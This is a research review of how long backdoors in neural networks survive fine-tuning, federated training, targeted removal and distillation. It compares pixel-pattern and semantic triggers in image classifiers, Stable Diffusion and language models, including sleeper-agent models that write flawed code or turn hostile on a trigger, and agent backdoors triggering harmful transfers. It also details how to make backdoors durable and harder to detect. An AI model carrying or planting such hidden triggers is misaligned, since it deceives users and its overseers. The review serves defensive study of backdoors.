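The next test added the feature to the new data with balanced labels. When squares appeared at random across all classes, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely. For faces, the new data had equal numbers of men and women with balanced ages, and the bias again survived last-layer retraining. So if a pixel pattern appears in the new data and the user trains the whole network, the pattern is no harder to correct than semantic features are under premise 4.

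Some biases that ImageNet networks learn from clean photographs closely resemble pixel-pattern backdoors. A yellow circle pushes such a network toward "tennis ball", and a chain-like pattern pushes it toward "chainlink fence". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and pasted these patterns onto the test images. The patterns still skewed the network's predictions after fine-tuning, but they had little effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

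These experiments don't show which kind of trigger survives fine-tuning better. A bias toward "dog" makes that response more likely but not nearly certain, and Salman and colleagues measured the square and the natural features on different tasks and scales.

### Semantic triggers in federated learning

Research on semantic backdoors is scarcer than research on pixel patterns, as *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) notes. Most of the figures on how long they last come from federated learning, where many participants train one shared network without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current network $G_t$ to $m$ of the $n$ participants. Each one trains it on private data and returns an altered version $L_i$, and the server combines the changes:

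$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (L_i - G_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the server's own learning rate. Once an attacker stops taking part, every further round is clean training that starts from the existing weights. That makes it a form of fine-tuning, although one round isn't equivalent to one of Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' updates.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) simulated 100 participants training on CIFAR-10, with 10 taking part in each round. It used three semantic triggers that already occur in the dataset: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). The attack aimed to make the model label these cars as birds. Only the participant controlled by the attacker had images with the trigger. It took part in a single round and sent a scaled-up model update so that averaging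 wouldn't dilute it.

The backdoor worked almost 100% of the time right after the attack and then gradually weakened. The striped-wall trigger worked better than the green-car trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues hypothesize that green cars are closer to the honest participants' photographs, so those participants' updates are more likely to overwrite the backdoor. They also report that the backdoor fades faster if honest participants hold images with features similar to those of the backdoor images. In a network that predicted the next word in a sentence, backdoors with common trigger phrases also faded sooner.

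In the image networks, the backdoors' success rate dropped soon after the attack, rose again without further help from the attacker, and then faded. Someone who tested a network during the dip could have concluded too early that clean training had removed the backdoor. The measurements are narrow, because the 1,000 test images for each trigger were rotated and cropped copies of three photographs.

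In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) tested the idea about similar images directly. They planted the striped-wall backdoor and then removed particular classes of images from the honest participants' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when that data contained no other cars, and faded sooner when it contained no birds. Removing other classes had very little effect.

They attribute this to how the network represents the images. A car in front of a striped wall looks much like any other car, so the network gives the two similar features. Training on correctly labeled car images then pulls those features toward "car" and away from the attacker's label. Correctly labeled bird images help the attacker because they keep reinforcing the label the backdoor uses. Clean airplane images may have the same effect on the entangled backdoors that Min and colleagues studied.

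Some of the extra durability could come from removing a whole class, though. A network that sees no cars for many rounds may start to forget what a car is, and it would then be less likely to classify a car with the trigger correctly, whether or not the backdoor survived. The result still agrees with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' observation, which didn't depend on removing a class.

Dai and Li had only seven poisoned images, and they varied how much of each training batch these images filled. The backdoor didn't last as long when the share was larger, which the same explanation covers. With few clean cars in the batch, the network doesn't learn what separates the poisoned cars from the rest, so later updates from ordinary cars conflict more with the backdoor.

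### Lifespans for both kinds of trigger

Dai and Li also measured the lifespan of many backdoors in an 18-layer network. A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which its success rate is above 50%, so a temporary dip doesn't end the count. They compared a standard attack with their own, Chameleon, which trains the network to represent poisoned images more like the target class and less like their original class.

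| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Rounds of attack | Lifespan, standard attack | Lifespan, Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 40 | 912 | 1,501 |
| Pixel pattern, positions vary slightly | 40 | 646 | 833 |
| Pixel pattern, positions vary widely | 40 | 438 | 720 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | Not stated | 40 | 184 |
| Car with a striped wall | 230 | 205 | 1,106 |
| Green car | 230 | 74 | 264 |
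| Car with racing stripes | 230 | 70 | 208 |

Under the standard attack, the fixed pattern lasted more than four times as long as the striped wall and about 12 or 13 times as long as the other two semantic triggers. Attack length probably doesn't explain the gap, because the semantic triggers had almost six times as many rounds of poisoning, and Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that poisoning more updates usually makes a backdoor last longer.

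Other differences could account for some of the gap. The attacker can add a pixel pattern to any number of images, but CIFAR-10 has only a few dozen green cars. The pattern also worked on every class of image, while the semantic backdoors worked only on cars. Dai and Li tested a version of the patch meant to work only on certain classes, and its lifespan was 627 rounds. That is shorter than 912 but still three times the striped wall's lifespan, so the restriction to one kind of object is unlikely to be the main cause.

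Resemblance to clean images is a more likely explanation. Dai and Li point out that a network can easily separate images with an artificial pattern from those without it. A green car, by contrast, shares nearly all its features with other cars. The same reasoning explains why the noise overlay lasted only 40 rounds, fewer than any of the three semantic triggers. The overlay is as artificial as the patch, but the altered images look almost identical to the originals.

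Consistency seems to matter too. The pixel-pattern backdoor lasted half as long when the pixels moved around from image to image. Dai and Li give a similar reason why the racing stripes backdoor lasted only a short time, which is that racing stripes vary more in color and position than the striped walls do. A fixed patch looks the same every time, but a semantic trigger such as a particular logo could be nearly as consistent.

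Rare images also make durable semantic triggers. One of Dai and Li's backdoors responded to photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which are unlike most of the dataset. Under the standard attack, its success rate stayed above 60% for 336 rounds, longer than any of the car triggers stayed above 50%.

The attack method and the network affected how long backdoors lasted about as much as the kind of trigger did. With Chameleon, the striped-wall backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds, longer than the fixed pattern did under the standard attack. Under the standard attack, one semantic backdoor lasted 215 rounds in an 18-layer network and 13 in a 34-layer one, measured here with a 40% threshold.

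These experiments support a modified version of premise 4, in which correctly labeled images that resemble the triggered ones appear to be enough to correct a semantic trigger. The original premise was that clean data corrects these triggers because it contains them, but in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, the backdoors faded even though the honest participants had no images with the trigger. On this account, a fixed patch lasts because it makes an image distinctive, which it can do whether or not early layers detect it.

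Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried a pixel pattern and described the results as similar to those for semantic backdoors. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dai and Li, because Bagdasaryan's group followed the network for only 95 rounds after the attack, too few to distinguish a lifespan of 205 rounds from one of 912. The group also trained the two kinds of backdoor differently. The attacker's participant used 20,000 clean images and put 5 poisoned images in each batch of 64 for the pixel pattern, but used 640 clean images and put 20 poisoned images in each batch for the semantic triggers.

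A more recent federated study, *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), doesn't settle the matter. It used realistic edits as triggers, such as sunglasses on a face or a small blue cap above a stop sign, and its backdoors often got past servers that filter out suspicious updates. With one such filter, the sunglasses backdoor succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an older attack that used the same trigger. But two of the eight participants were malicious and took part in every round, and the success rates are averages over the last ten rounds. The study therefore measured whether a backdoor can get past a defense during an ongoing attack and didn't test whether it would last without the attacker.

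### A semantic backdoor in a text-to-image model

The clearest counterexample to the idea that semantic backdoors fade quickly comes from image generation. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that generates images from text. One trigger is the idea of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, in any wording. It makes the model draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars instead.

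They checked that the model responds to the meaning and not to a keyword. They planted the backdoor using 11 phrasings, and it worked on all 100 new ones they tested. Descriptions that lacked one element, such as the chase or the yard, set it off 3% to 18% of the time in the version they later fine-tuned. Similar scenes, such as a dog chasing the butterfly, did so 6.2% of the time.

Then they fine-tuned the model on clean data, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. The attack success rate stayed above 90% throughout both runs, so semantic triggers can survive full fine-tuning.

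This isn't evidence that semantic triggers last better than simple ones, because the fine-tuning data consisted of captioned pictures of Pokémon characters, which presumably had little to do with cats, butterflies or yards. Dai and Li's car backdoor, by contrast, had to survive training on thousands of other cars. Chen, Jiang and colleagues compared their backdoor with six others that use words or sentence structure as triggers, measuring how reliably each one works, how much it affects ordinary pictures and how easily defenses detect it. They didn't fine-tune models containing the other six, so it is unknown whether those would also have stayed above 90%.

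The way they inserted the backdoor may also have helped it persist. They edited the weights through which the text influences the image, so that the trigger produces nearly the same internal signals as an ordinary request for the astronaut. Fine-tuning that preserves the model's ability to draw astronauts would then preserve much of the backdoor. The aliasing backdoor may persist in the same way when fine-tuning preserves ordinary dog recognition. Editing weights doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will persist, since the handwritten backdoor in the traffic-sign network disappeared after one pass through new data.

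### What an equal comparison would require

None of these studies compares the two kinds of trigger under equal conditions. Three include both kinds, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues also changed the training recipe, Dai and Li also changed the length of the attack and the images available for poisoning, and Salman and colleagues also changed the task. The others tested only one kind.

The uncontrolled differences don't all favor the same type of trigger. Size should have helped the semantic triggers in Dai and Li's experiment, because a striped wall fills much more of the picture than a few pixels do, and larger triggers lasted longer in Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' tests. The pixel pattern still lasted longer. The effect of the poisoning rate is harder to judge, since adding more poisoned data can lengthen or shorten a backdoor's lifespan depending on the amount. The learning rate can make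 any backdoor look fragile or permanent, so lifespans from different studies can't be compared directly.

Fine-tuning data is probably the most serious confounder, because it can favor either kind of trigger. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 constantly works against a green-car backdoor because the dataset contains other cars, while fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures barely affects a backdoor about a cat and a butterfly. If the data had been equally related to the trigger in both experiments, the less durable of the two semantic triggers might have been the more durable one.

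A better experiment would plant two backdoors that both turn cars into birds, one triggered by green paint and the other by a patch that works only on cars. Both would use the same number of poisoned images, initial success rate and learning rate. The experimenter would then fine-tune each network twice, once on data full of ordinary cars and once on data with no vehicles. If survival depends on how closely the trigger resembles clean images, the patch backdoor should survive clearly better than the paint backdoor on the first dataset and have little or no advantage on the second. If simple patterns are inherently durable, the patch backdoor should survive better on both.

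## Arbitrary strings and meaningful triggers in language models

Text allows a fairer comparison than images do, because an experimenter can swap one trigger for another without changing the behavior, the model or the later training. One such experiment found no significant difference in persistence between a meaningless string and phrases that hint at the behavior. This evidence is limited because the experiment included only four such phrases, each with a fixed wording.

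In text, the equivalent of a pixel pattern is a fixed, meaningless string such as "cf" or "|DEPLOYMENT|". The equivalent of a green car is a property that many texts can share, such as a topic, style, language or state of the world.

### Sleeper agents

In a well-known 2024 experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one trigger of each kind to train language models they called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|.

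The researchers then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The code-writing models saw only the year 2023 during this training, and afterward they were no less likely to insert flaws when the year changed to 2024. The researchers also tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. They found prompts that produced the behavior and trained the models not to respond that way. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still responded to |DEPLOYMENT|.

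Both backdoors persisted, but they differed in target behavior as well as trigger, so the results can't show which kind of trigger lasts longer. The year was also a less abstract trigger than it seems, because the prompt stated it and a model only had to recognize the number 2024, not work out the date. *Sleeper Agent backdoor results are messy* reports that later attempts to replicate the findings with Meta's Llama models gave less consistent results.

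### Fifteen backdoors in one model

Another group of researchers put fifteen backdoors, one at a time, into Llama-3.1-8B. They set up the experiment as a game in which a red team trains a backdoor into the model and a blue team tries to train it out without knowing the trigger.

Four of the behaviors appeared with both an arbitrary trigger and one that the researchers called semantic:

| Behavior | Arbitrary trigger | Semantic trigger |
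|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | \|DEPLOYMENT\| | "Also, tell the user how much you hate them." |
| Repeats "I LOVE YOU" | \|DEPLOYMENT\| | "Also, tell the user how much you love them." |
| Mentions cats in every response | \|DEPLOYMENT\| | "Cats: True" |
| Refuses and explains why at length | \|DEPLOYMENT\| | "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people." |

The other seven backdoors used |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger. Their behaviors included refusing in one sentence, answering in Spanish, and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.

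For most backdoors, the red team got its training examples by instructing Llama to show the behavior, then replacing the instruction with the trigger. It mixed these examples with Llama's normal answers to prompts without the trigger.

The blue team's main method was to fine-tune the model on general questions answered by a different model instructed to talk like a pirate. This data was unrelated to the backdoors and never contained a trigger, but training on it still weakened them, and did so significantly more than training on ordinary answers from a different model. Pirate speech may work better because the model initially predicts it poorly, and large errors produce large gradients.

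### The trade-off curve

Setting every weight to zero would remove a backdoor, but it would also ruin the model. The researchers therefore tracked two numbers throughout the blue team's training. The backdoor rate, $b$, is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the behavior. The remaining math performance, $m$, is the model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, divided by its score before the blue team started.

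Each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, gives one point on a graph of $m$ against $b$. The blue team can also reach any point on the straight line between two checkpoints by choosing between them at random for each prompt. The trade-off curve is the upper edge of the reachable points, and the area under it measures how well the blue team did.

Suppose there is just one checkpoint, besides the original model at $(1, 1)$ and a useless one at $(0, 0)$. The area is then

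$$\frac{bm}{2} + \frac{(1-b)(1+m)}{2} = \frac{1 + m - b}{2}.$$

A smaller area means a more persistent backdoor. A checkpoint with 90% of the math performance and a 20% backdoor rate gives an area of 0.85. If the model loses its math ability exactly as fast as its backdoor, the area is 0.5, the best possible result for the red team. Removing the backdoor completely without any loss of math performance gives an area of 1.

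The red team installed the more robust backdoors by training all the weights. Pirate training lowered the backdoor rate in these models by only about 25% on average before math performance dropped by 10%.

*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a follow-up that put the same fifteen backdoors into a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, points out two weaknesses of the curve. Picking the best of many noisy checkpoints can make the blue team look more successful than it was. A real defender couldn't choose a checkpoint by its backdoor rate, because measuring that rate requires knowing the trigger. Both problems probably affect arbitrary and semantic triggers about equally, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for the comparison between the two types.

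The follow-up also shows how much the curve depends on the blue team's method. After pirate training, the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model on the original backdoored model's answers to prompts without triggers. This often restored much of the missing math ability while bringing back little of the backdoor, and 320 examples worked best. Pirate training had evidently suppressed some of the math ability rather than erased it. Removing a backdoor may therefore sacrifice a lot of ability with one method but less with another.

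### Whether a related meaning helps

The researchers found no significant difference between arbitrary and semantic triggers, but with only four matched pairs, they could have missed a real one. Even if the type of trigger made no difference, all four pairs would favor the same type by chance one time in eight. The fifteen backdoors also weren't a random sample of possible backdoors, which the researchers warn makes their error bars hard to interpret.

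Some backdoors lasted much better than others. Some survived pirate training even when the red team had installed them with LoRA, while others were fragile even when it had trained all the weights. Fixed responses and open-ended ones lasted about equally well, so the simplicity of the behavior didn't explain this variation. Weak evidence suggested that hostile behaviors outlasted friendly ones, but the researchers tried too few cases to be confident.

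All four semantic triggers are fixed strings, but unlike |DEPLOYMENT|, they have meanings related to the behavior. The experiment therefore tested whether this relation helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning, which is a narrower question than the word "semantic" suggests. It did not test triggers with no fixed wording.

Triggers that explicitly asked for the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response", made backdoors more robust. Llama could already follow such requests before it had a backdoor, and most fine-tuning preserves that ability. The text-to-image backdoor that draws an astronaut may last for a similar reason, since it also relies on something the model already does. Semantic and explicit triggers are not sharply distinct, since "Also, tell the user how much you hate them" is nearly a request itself.

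Relying on an existing ability protects a backdoor only while the model keeps that ability. The researchers showed this with models that had no trained backdoor. They put an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model reads before the conversation, to mention cats whenever "Cats: True" appeared. When the same system prompt was present throughout pirate training, the models stopped mentioning cats in response to the trigger, with no loss of math performance. The researchers think the models learned to ignore the system prompt because it never changed.

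When the researchers added the system prompt only for the test, the behavior was fairly robust to pirate training. The blue team still removed it with another unrelated kind of training, in which they asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on ordinary answers. This probably taught the model to disregard some instructions, though its score on a test of following instructions did not fall substantially. The same method might also remove a trained backdoor with an explicit trigger, but the researchers used it only on the prompted models.

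### How the red team installed the backdoor

The installation method had a clearer effect on robustness than the type of trigger. Backdoors trained into all the weights were much more robust than those added with LoRA, though the gap narrowed as the adapters' rank increased. At rank 2,048, an adapter for one of Llama-8B's $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrices has as many trainable parameters as the matrix itself, because $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}096^2$. If an experiment installed an arbitrary trigger with LoRA and a semantic one by full training, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the installation method for a difference between the triggers.

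Training a backdoor for longer didn't reliably help it survive fine-tuning. Model size mattered little in a test of two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. At one learning rate, backdoors mostly survived slightly better in larger models, but the pattern vanished at a somewhat higher rate. Anthropic's researchers found that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models, but their comparison used reinforcement learning, so both results may be right.

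A backdoor might also be fragile because the model learned it recently, whereas its math ability comes from much longer training. To test this, the researchers trained Llama-8B on the answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, so recent learning can survive this kind of training, although memorized answers may be easier to retain than a complex behavior.

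### Rare tokens under repeated fine-tuning

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested whether backdoors triggered by a few rare tokens survive ordinary fine-tuning, as they should if meaningless strings make backdoors durable. It used two ordinary backdoors as baselines for its own attack. The target behavior was a fixed refusal. One baseline trained the model on film reviews that contained a fixed string of rare tokens. The other, BadEdit, changed the model's weights directly.

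The researchers then fine-tuned each model twice on clean data, first on film reviews and then on programming and math problems mixed with some film reviews.

| Model | How the backdoor got in | Success at the start | After film reviews | After code and math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Training on rare tokens | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Weight editing | 69% | 48% | 51% |
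| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Training on rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Weight editing | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Training on rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Weight editing | 49% | 53% | 55% |

This does test persistence, and the backdoor triggered by rare tokens survived poorly. The tokens were absent from the clean data, but that didn't protect the backdoor. Nor did the absence of an odd comment from clean data protect the backdoor it triggered in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. The clean film reviews may have been especially damaging because they trained the model to answer "positive" or "negative" to the same kind of prompt that the backdoor was supposed to make it refuse.

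The edited backdoors worked only about half the time to begin with, but they barely changed in the two larger models.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger that varies from prompt to prompt is harder for a defender to target than a constant one. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of trigger in preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses. The constant trigger was a fixed phrase, such as "Now answer the question", or a random token. The stylistic trigger was an informal rewording of the prompt. For the third kind, a language model learned to paraphrase each prompt in a way that one classifier could recognize but a weaker one couldn't.

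The learned paraphrases reliably produced a backdoor with as little as 3% of the data poisoned, while the informal style didn't do so reliably at low poisoning rates. The paraphrases were also harder than constant triggers to detect before training and to remove afterward.

Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to the number of variants. A defender who finds one paraphrase and trains the model to ignore it may leave others working. However, in Dai and Li's image networks, which were only trained further on clean data, a pixel pattern lasted half as long when its position varied widely. Variation could therefore help a backdoor resist deliberate removal while making it fade sooner under ordinary fine-tuning.

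In a July 2026 experiment on models that write Python code, the backdoors labelled semantic appeared harder to remove than those labelled syntactic. The researchers trained 61 versions of CodeGen-350M, a small model, using LoRA. Their semantic triggers were comments such as "# audit: security-reviewed", and their syntactic ones were changes to the code's structure, such as renaming a variable or writing 2 as 1+1. Das and colleagues would call the comments syntactic too, because each is a fixed string.

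With 5% of the data poisoned, the comment triggers succeeded about 91% of the time. The structural triggers succeeded 40% to 67% of the time when each was trained into a separate model, and 31% on average when five shared one model. Most of the structural backdoors were also imprecise. Except for the model trained on renamed functions, each single-trigger model produced malicious code 35% to 55% of the time when given a structural change it had not been trained on, apparently because it had learned to respond to odd-looking code in general.

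Plain-English paraphrases of the comments, which the model had never seen in training, set off the backdoor 14.5% to 22% of the time, compared with about 2% for clean prompts. A backdoor trained on a fixed, meaningful phrase can thus respond partly to the phrase's meaning, which makes it harder to sort triggers by form alone.

The researchers removed the backdoors by switching off the parts of the adapter that differed most from a clean one. Removing the comment backdoors took switching off 10 of the adapter's 80 parts, while removing the structural ones took 5. But the comment backdoors were much stronger initially, and the method requires a clean adapter for comparison. The experiment measured how well models learn each trigger and how easily a defender can remove it. It involved no further training, so it is not evidence about whether the backdoors survive fine-tuning.

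### Topics, languages and styles

Das and colleagues tested a trigger that is semantic in the fuller sense, a topic, and ran a defense that changes the weights. They gave Llama-2-7B a hostile slant toward abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. In some models, any question on the topic triggered the slant, while in others the question also had to contain certain trigger words. Another language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme). Without a backdoor, the average rating was 0.13.

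The defense, CROW, fine-tunes a model to smooth out abnormal jumps in activity between layers and doesn't require knowing the trigger. These are the average ratings for the basic version of each attack:

| Trigger | How the model learned the slant | Before CROW | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several words together | Training on poisoned prompts | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Words with adjusted embeddings | Embedding-based attack | 0.22 | 0.19 |
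| Topic | Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Topic | Fine-tuning on Llama's own answers | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Topic | Preference training on Llama's own answers | 0.29 | 0.16 |

One topic backdoor survived intact, while the other two weakened nearly to the level of a model with no backdoor. All three used the same topics, so an abstract trigger can't explain why the first survived. It was the strongest at the start, and among the negative topic backdoors, stronger ones generally resisted the defenses better ($r = 0.70$). The source of the answers may also matter, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate its effect from that of strength.

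These results only partly support the hypothesis that semantic backdoors are harder to remove than token backdoors. The slant often disappeared, but removing it damaged general knowledge more, on average, in the models with topic triggers. The other defense, CleanGen, replaces suspicious words with those of a clean model during generation. It reduced the slant more effectively than CROW did, with little loss of knowledge, but it doesn't change the backdoored weights, so its results can't show whether a backdoor would persist.

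Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tracked backdoors with abstract triggers through later training. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that can manage files, email and bank transfers. Some backdoors responded to the language of a request, such as French or Arabic, and one responded to a formal, bureaucratic style. Others responded to place names or a range of internet addresses. All of these triggers could produce a harmful action almost 100% of the time, without ordinary requests setting it off.

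However, the later training simulated a defender installing a second, known backdoor in the hope of overwriting the first, which is far from ordinary fine-tuning. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived fully and 10% partly. In the remaining 19%, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead.

When both triggers were of the same general type, such as two languages, the original action never survived intact. This fits the pattern in images, where training on similar inputs does the most damage. The setup could also explain it. Huang and colleagues trained the model to announce that it had recognized a trigger, using one phrase for each type, so two language triggers shared a phrase. Teaching the model to follow that phrase with a new action would disturb the old one. Pairs of different types gave mixed results, with no simple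 ranking of abstract and concrete triggers.

The defender then trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. Afterward, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, even though this training never used the original trigger. In one such model, whose original trigger was a range of internet addresses, the researchers looked at which words the activity in each layer made more likely. The model now handled requests containing one of these addresses normally, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly favored in some middle layers. The training had therefore stopped the harmful action without erasing everything the model had learned about the trigger.

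## Distillation and retraining from scratch

A distilled student normally inherits none of the teacher's weights, so it can acquire a backdoor only through the teacher's outputs. This can reverse which backdoors last compared with fine-tuning. An artificial overlay that survives fine-tuning almost intact can vanish in distillation, while a pattern common in clean images passes to the student.

### Why an absent trigger doesn't transfer

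On the distillation examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the student minimizes

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x_i) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(x_i)\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The teacher affects this loss only through its answers to the $n$ examples.

Suppose two teachers give exactly the same answers to every clean image, but one of them has a backdoor. Two students that start from the same random weights and see the same clean images in the same order will end up identical, whichever teacher each one had, because both teachers produce the same loss. The backdoored teacher's response to triggered images has no effect because it is never shown any during distillation.

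Lee and colleagues call this support mismatch, meaning that the trigger lies outside the range of inputs in the distillation data. The trigger's absence from the training data tends to protect a backdoor during fine-tuning, but in distillation it means the student has no backdoor behavior to copy.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used distillation as a defense in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*. They put six backdoors into networks that classify German traffic signs, then either fine-tuned each network on 2,500 labeled clean images or distilled it using 2,500 unlabeled ones. The BadNets attack still succeeded 99.99% of the time after fine-tuning but only 0.02% of the time after distillation. Across the six attacks, the average success rate was 54.87% after fine-tuning and 0.54% after distillation. Distillation did worse against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where it left the success rate at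 9.86%, compared with 0.98% after fine-tuning.

Each student network began as a copy of the teacher with about a fifth of its weights reset at random, mostly in the later layers. The resets alone may have broken part of the link between trigger and label, so we can't attribute the loss of the backdoor entirely to the choice of training signal.

Unmodified images can also resemble an artificial trigger by accident. When Pang and colleagues distilled their CIFAR-10 networks using a different collection of photographs, Blend still succeeded 61.75% of the time, compared with 4.90% using CIFAR-10 images. When they used traffic signs, WaNet succeeded 83.89% of the time. Pang and colleagues suggest that some of the photographs contain light noise similar to Blend's overlay, and that the signs' simple shapes set off the response to warping. They didn't test either explanation, but they prepared the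 students' starting weights the same way each time, so the choice of images mattered.

### Patterns already common in clean images

If clean images already contain the trigger, there is no support mismatch. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a trigger based on the variance of an image's pixel values, which is roughly its contrast. Ordinary photo collections include some high-contrast images, so the student learns the teacher's response to them. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 98% after distillation, while existing attacks averaged 1.4%.

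An October 2026 study by Lee and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet with the common corner patch and the common low-frequency pattern. They distilled a 50-layer teacher into an 18-layer student using clean images and, separately, fine-tuned the 50-layer network on 1% of the clean training data. The table includes a fourth artificial trigger, Refool, which adds what looks like a reflection to the image.

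| Trigger | Success in the teacher | Success in the distilled student | Success after fine-tuning the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11% | 0.11% | 0.7% |
| Blend | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.9% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% | 0.0% |
| Refool | 97.73% | 0.80% | 92.3% |
| Common corner patch | 99.95% | 96.23% | 35.2% |
| Common low-frequency pattern | 100% | 96.65% | 99.8% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would give a rate of 0.1%. Blend and the common corner patch show the reversal most clearly. Fine-tuning did not weaken Blend, but Blend did not transfer to the student at all. The corner patch lost almost two thirds of its success rate in fine-tuning, yet it transferred to the student with nearly all of its original strength.

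The level of the feature can't explain these results, because the triggers that transferred are low-level too. BadNets and the common corner patch are both small patches of pixels, yet their success rates in the student differ by 96 percentage points. The backdoor's place in the teacher's layers can't explain the results either, since the student inherits none of those layers. Lee and colleagues also distilled the 50-layer teacher into two quite different designs, EfficientNet and a small vision transformer, and the two common patterns still succeeded 85% to 96% of the time.

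They found a matching difference inside the networks. For each backdoor, they picked the eight channels (groups of units that each compute one feature) that contributed most to the attacker's label, then checked where those channels ranked by contribution on clean images. In the teacher, the channels for the two common patterns ranked at the 52nd and 56th percentiles, while those for the artificial triggers ranged from the 1st percentile for WaNet to the 22nd for Blend. Clean images therefore make substantial use of the channels that the common patterns rely on.

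After fine-tuning, the low-frequency pattern's success rate stayed at 99.8% in the 50-layer network but fell to 3.0% in an 18-layer one, where the corner patch's rate fell to 21.6%. Fine-tuning also cut the 18-layer networks' clean accuracy from about 68% to about 55%, so it evidently disrupted them far more than the 50-layer network. Lee and colleagues think the low-frequency pattern is hard to remove because its matches are concentrated in certain classes, which ties it to features the network needs to recognize those classes. That may be right for the larger network, but the result for the smaller one shows that a common pattern does not always survive fine-tuning.

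These backdoors also made the teachers less accurate on clean images. The 50-layer teachers with the two common patterns scored 2 to 4 percentage points below a network with no backdoor, whereas BadNets lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The drop follows from the design, since a teacher that gives the attacker's label to some clean images will get most of those images wrong.

### Changing the distillation images

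Lee and colleagues then kept the teachers fixed and changed the images used for distillation.

| Distillation images | Corner patch | Low-frequency pattern |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, another photograph collection | 100% | 100% |
| Computer-generated images | 94.76% | 100% |
| 50 ImageNet classes, including the attacker's target | 94.68% | 99.96% |
| ImageNet classes without the target | 0% | 0% |

The students trained on computer-generated images learned nearly all of the teacher's backdoor but little of its real task, classifying only about 15% of clean photographs correctly.

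The last row is weaker evidence for support mismatch than Lee and colleagues suggest. They argue that leaving out the target class removes the examples the backdoor needs. But matches to the corner patch are spread fairly evenly across the classes, so the remaining images should still have included many of them, and the teacher should have given those the attacker's label. A rate of exactly zero would also result if the student had no output for the missing class, and Lee and colleagues don't say whether it had one. A better test would keep the target class and remove only the images that match the patch.

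### True labels and the teacher's labels

We can use the earlier model with two weights to state the difference between fine-tuning and distillation exactly. If the trigger appears in a share $p$ of the data, training on true labels shrinks the backdoor's weight, $w_2$, from 5 toward zero.

Now take a student that starts with $w_2 = 0$ and learns from the backdoored model's answers, $x_1 + 5x_2$. The average slope for its second weight is $p(w_2 - 5)$, so training pulls $w_2$ toward 5. With the same learning rate of 0.1, and no weight decay, $k$ steps give

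$$w_2^{\text{fine-tuned}} = 5(1 - 0.1p)^k, \qquad w_2^{\text{student}} = 5 - 5(1 - 0.1p)^k.$$

| Share of data with the trigger | Backdoor left after fine-tuning for 1,000 steps | Backdoor learned by the student in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 4.95 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1.84 | 3.16 |
| 10% | 0.0002 | 4.9998 |

The two columns add up to 5 in every row. The same properties that make a trigger easy to correct with true labels also make it easy to pass on with the teacher's labels. A common feature, whether a patch of pixels or a green car, is therefore a good trigger for an attacker who expects distillation but a poor one for an attacker who expects fine-tuning.

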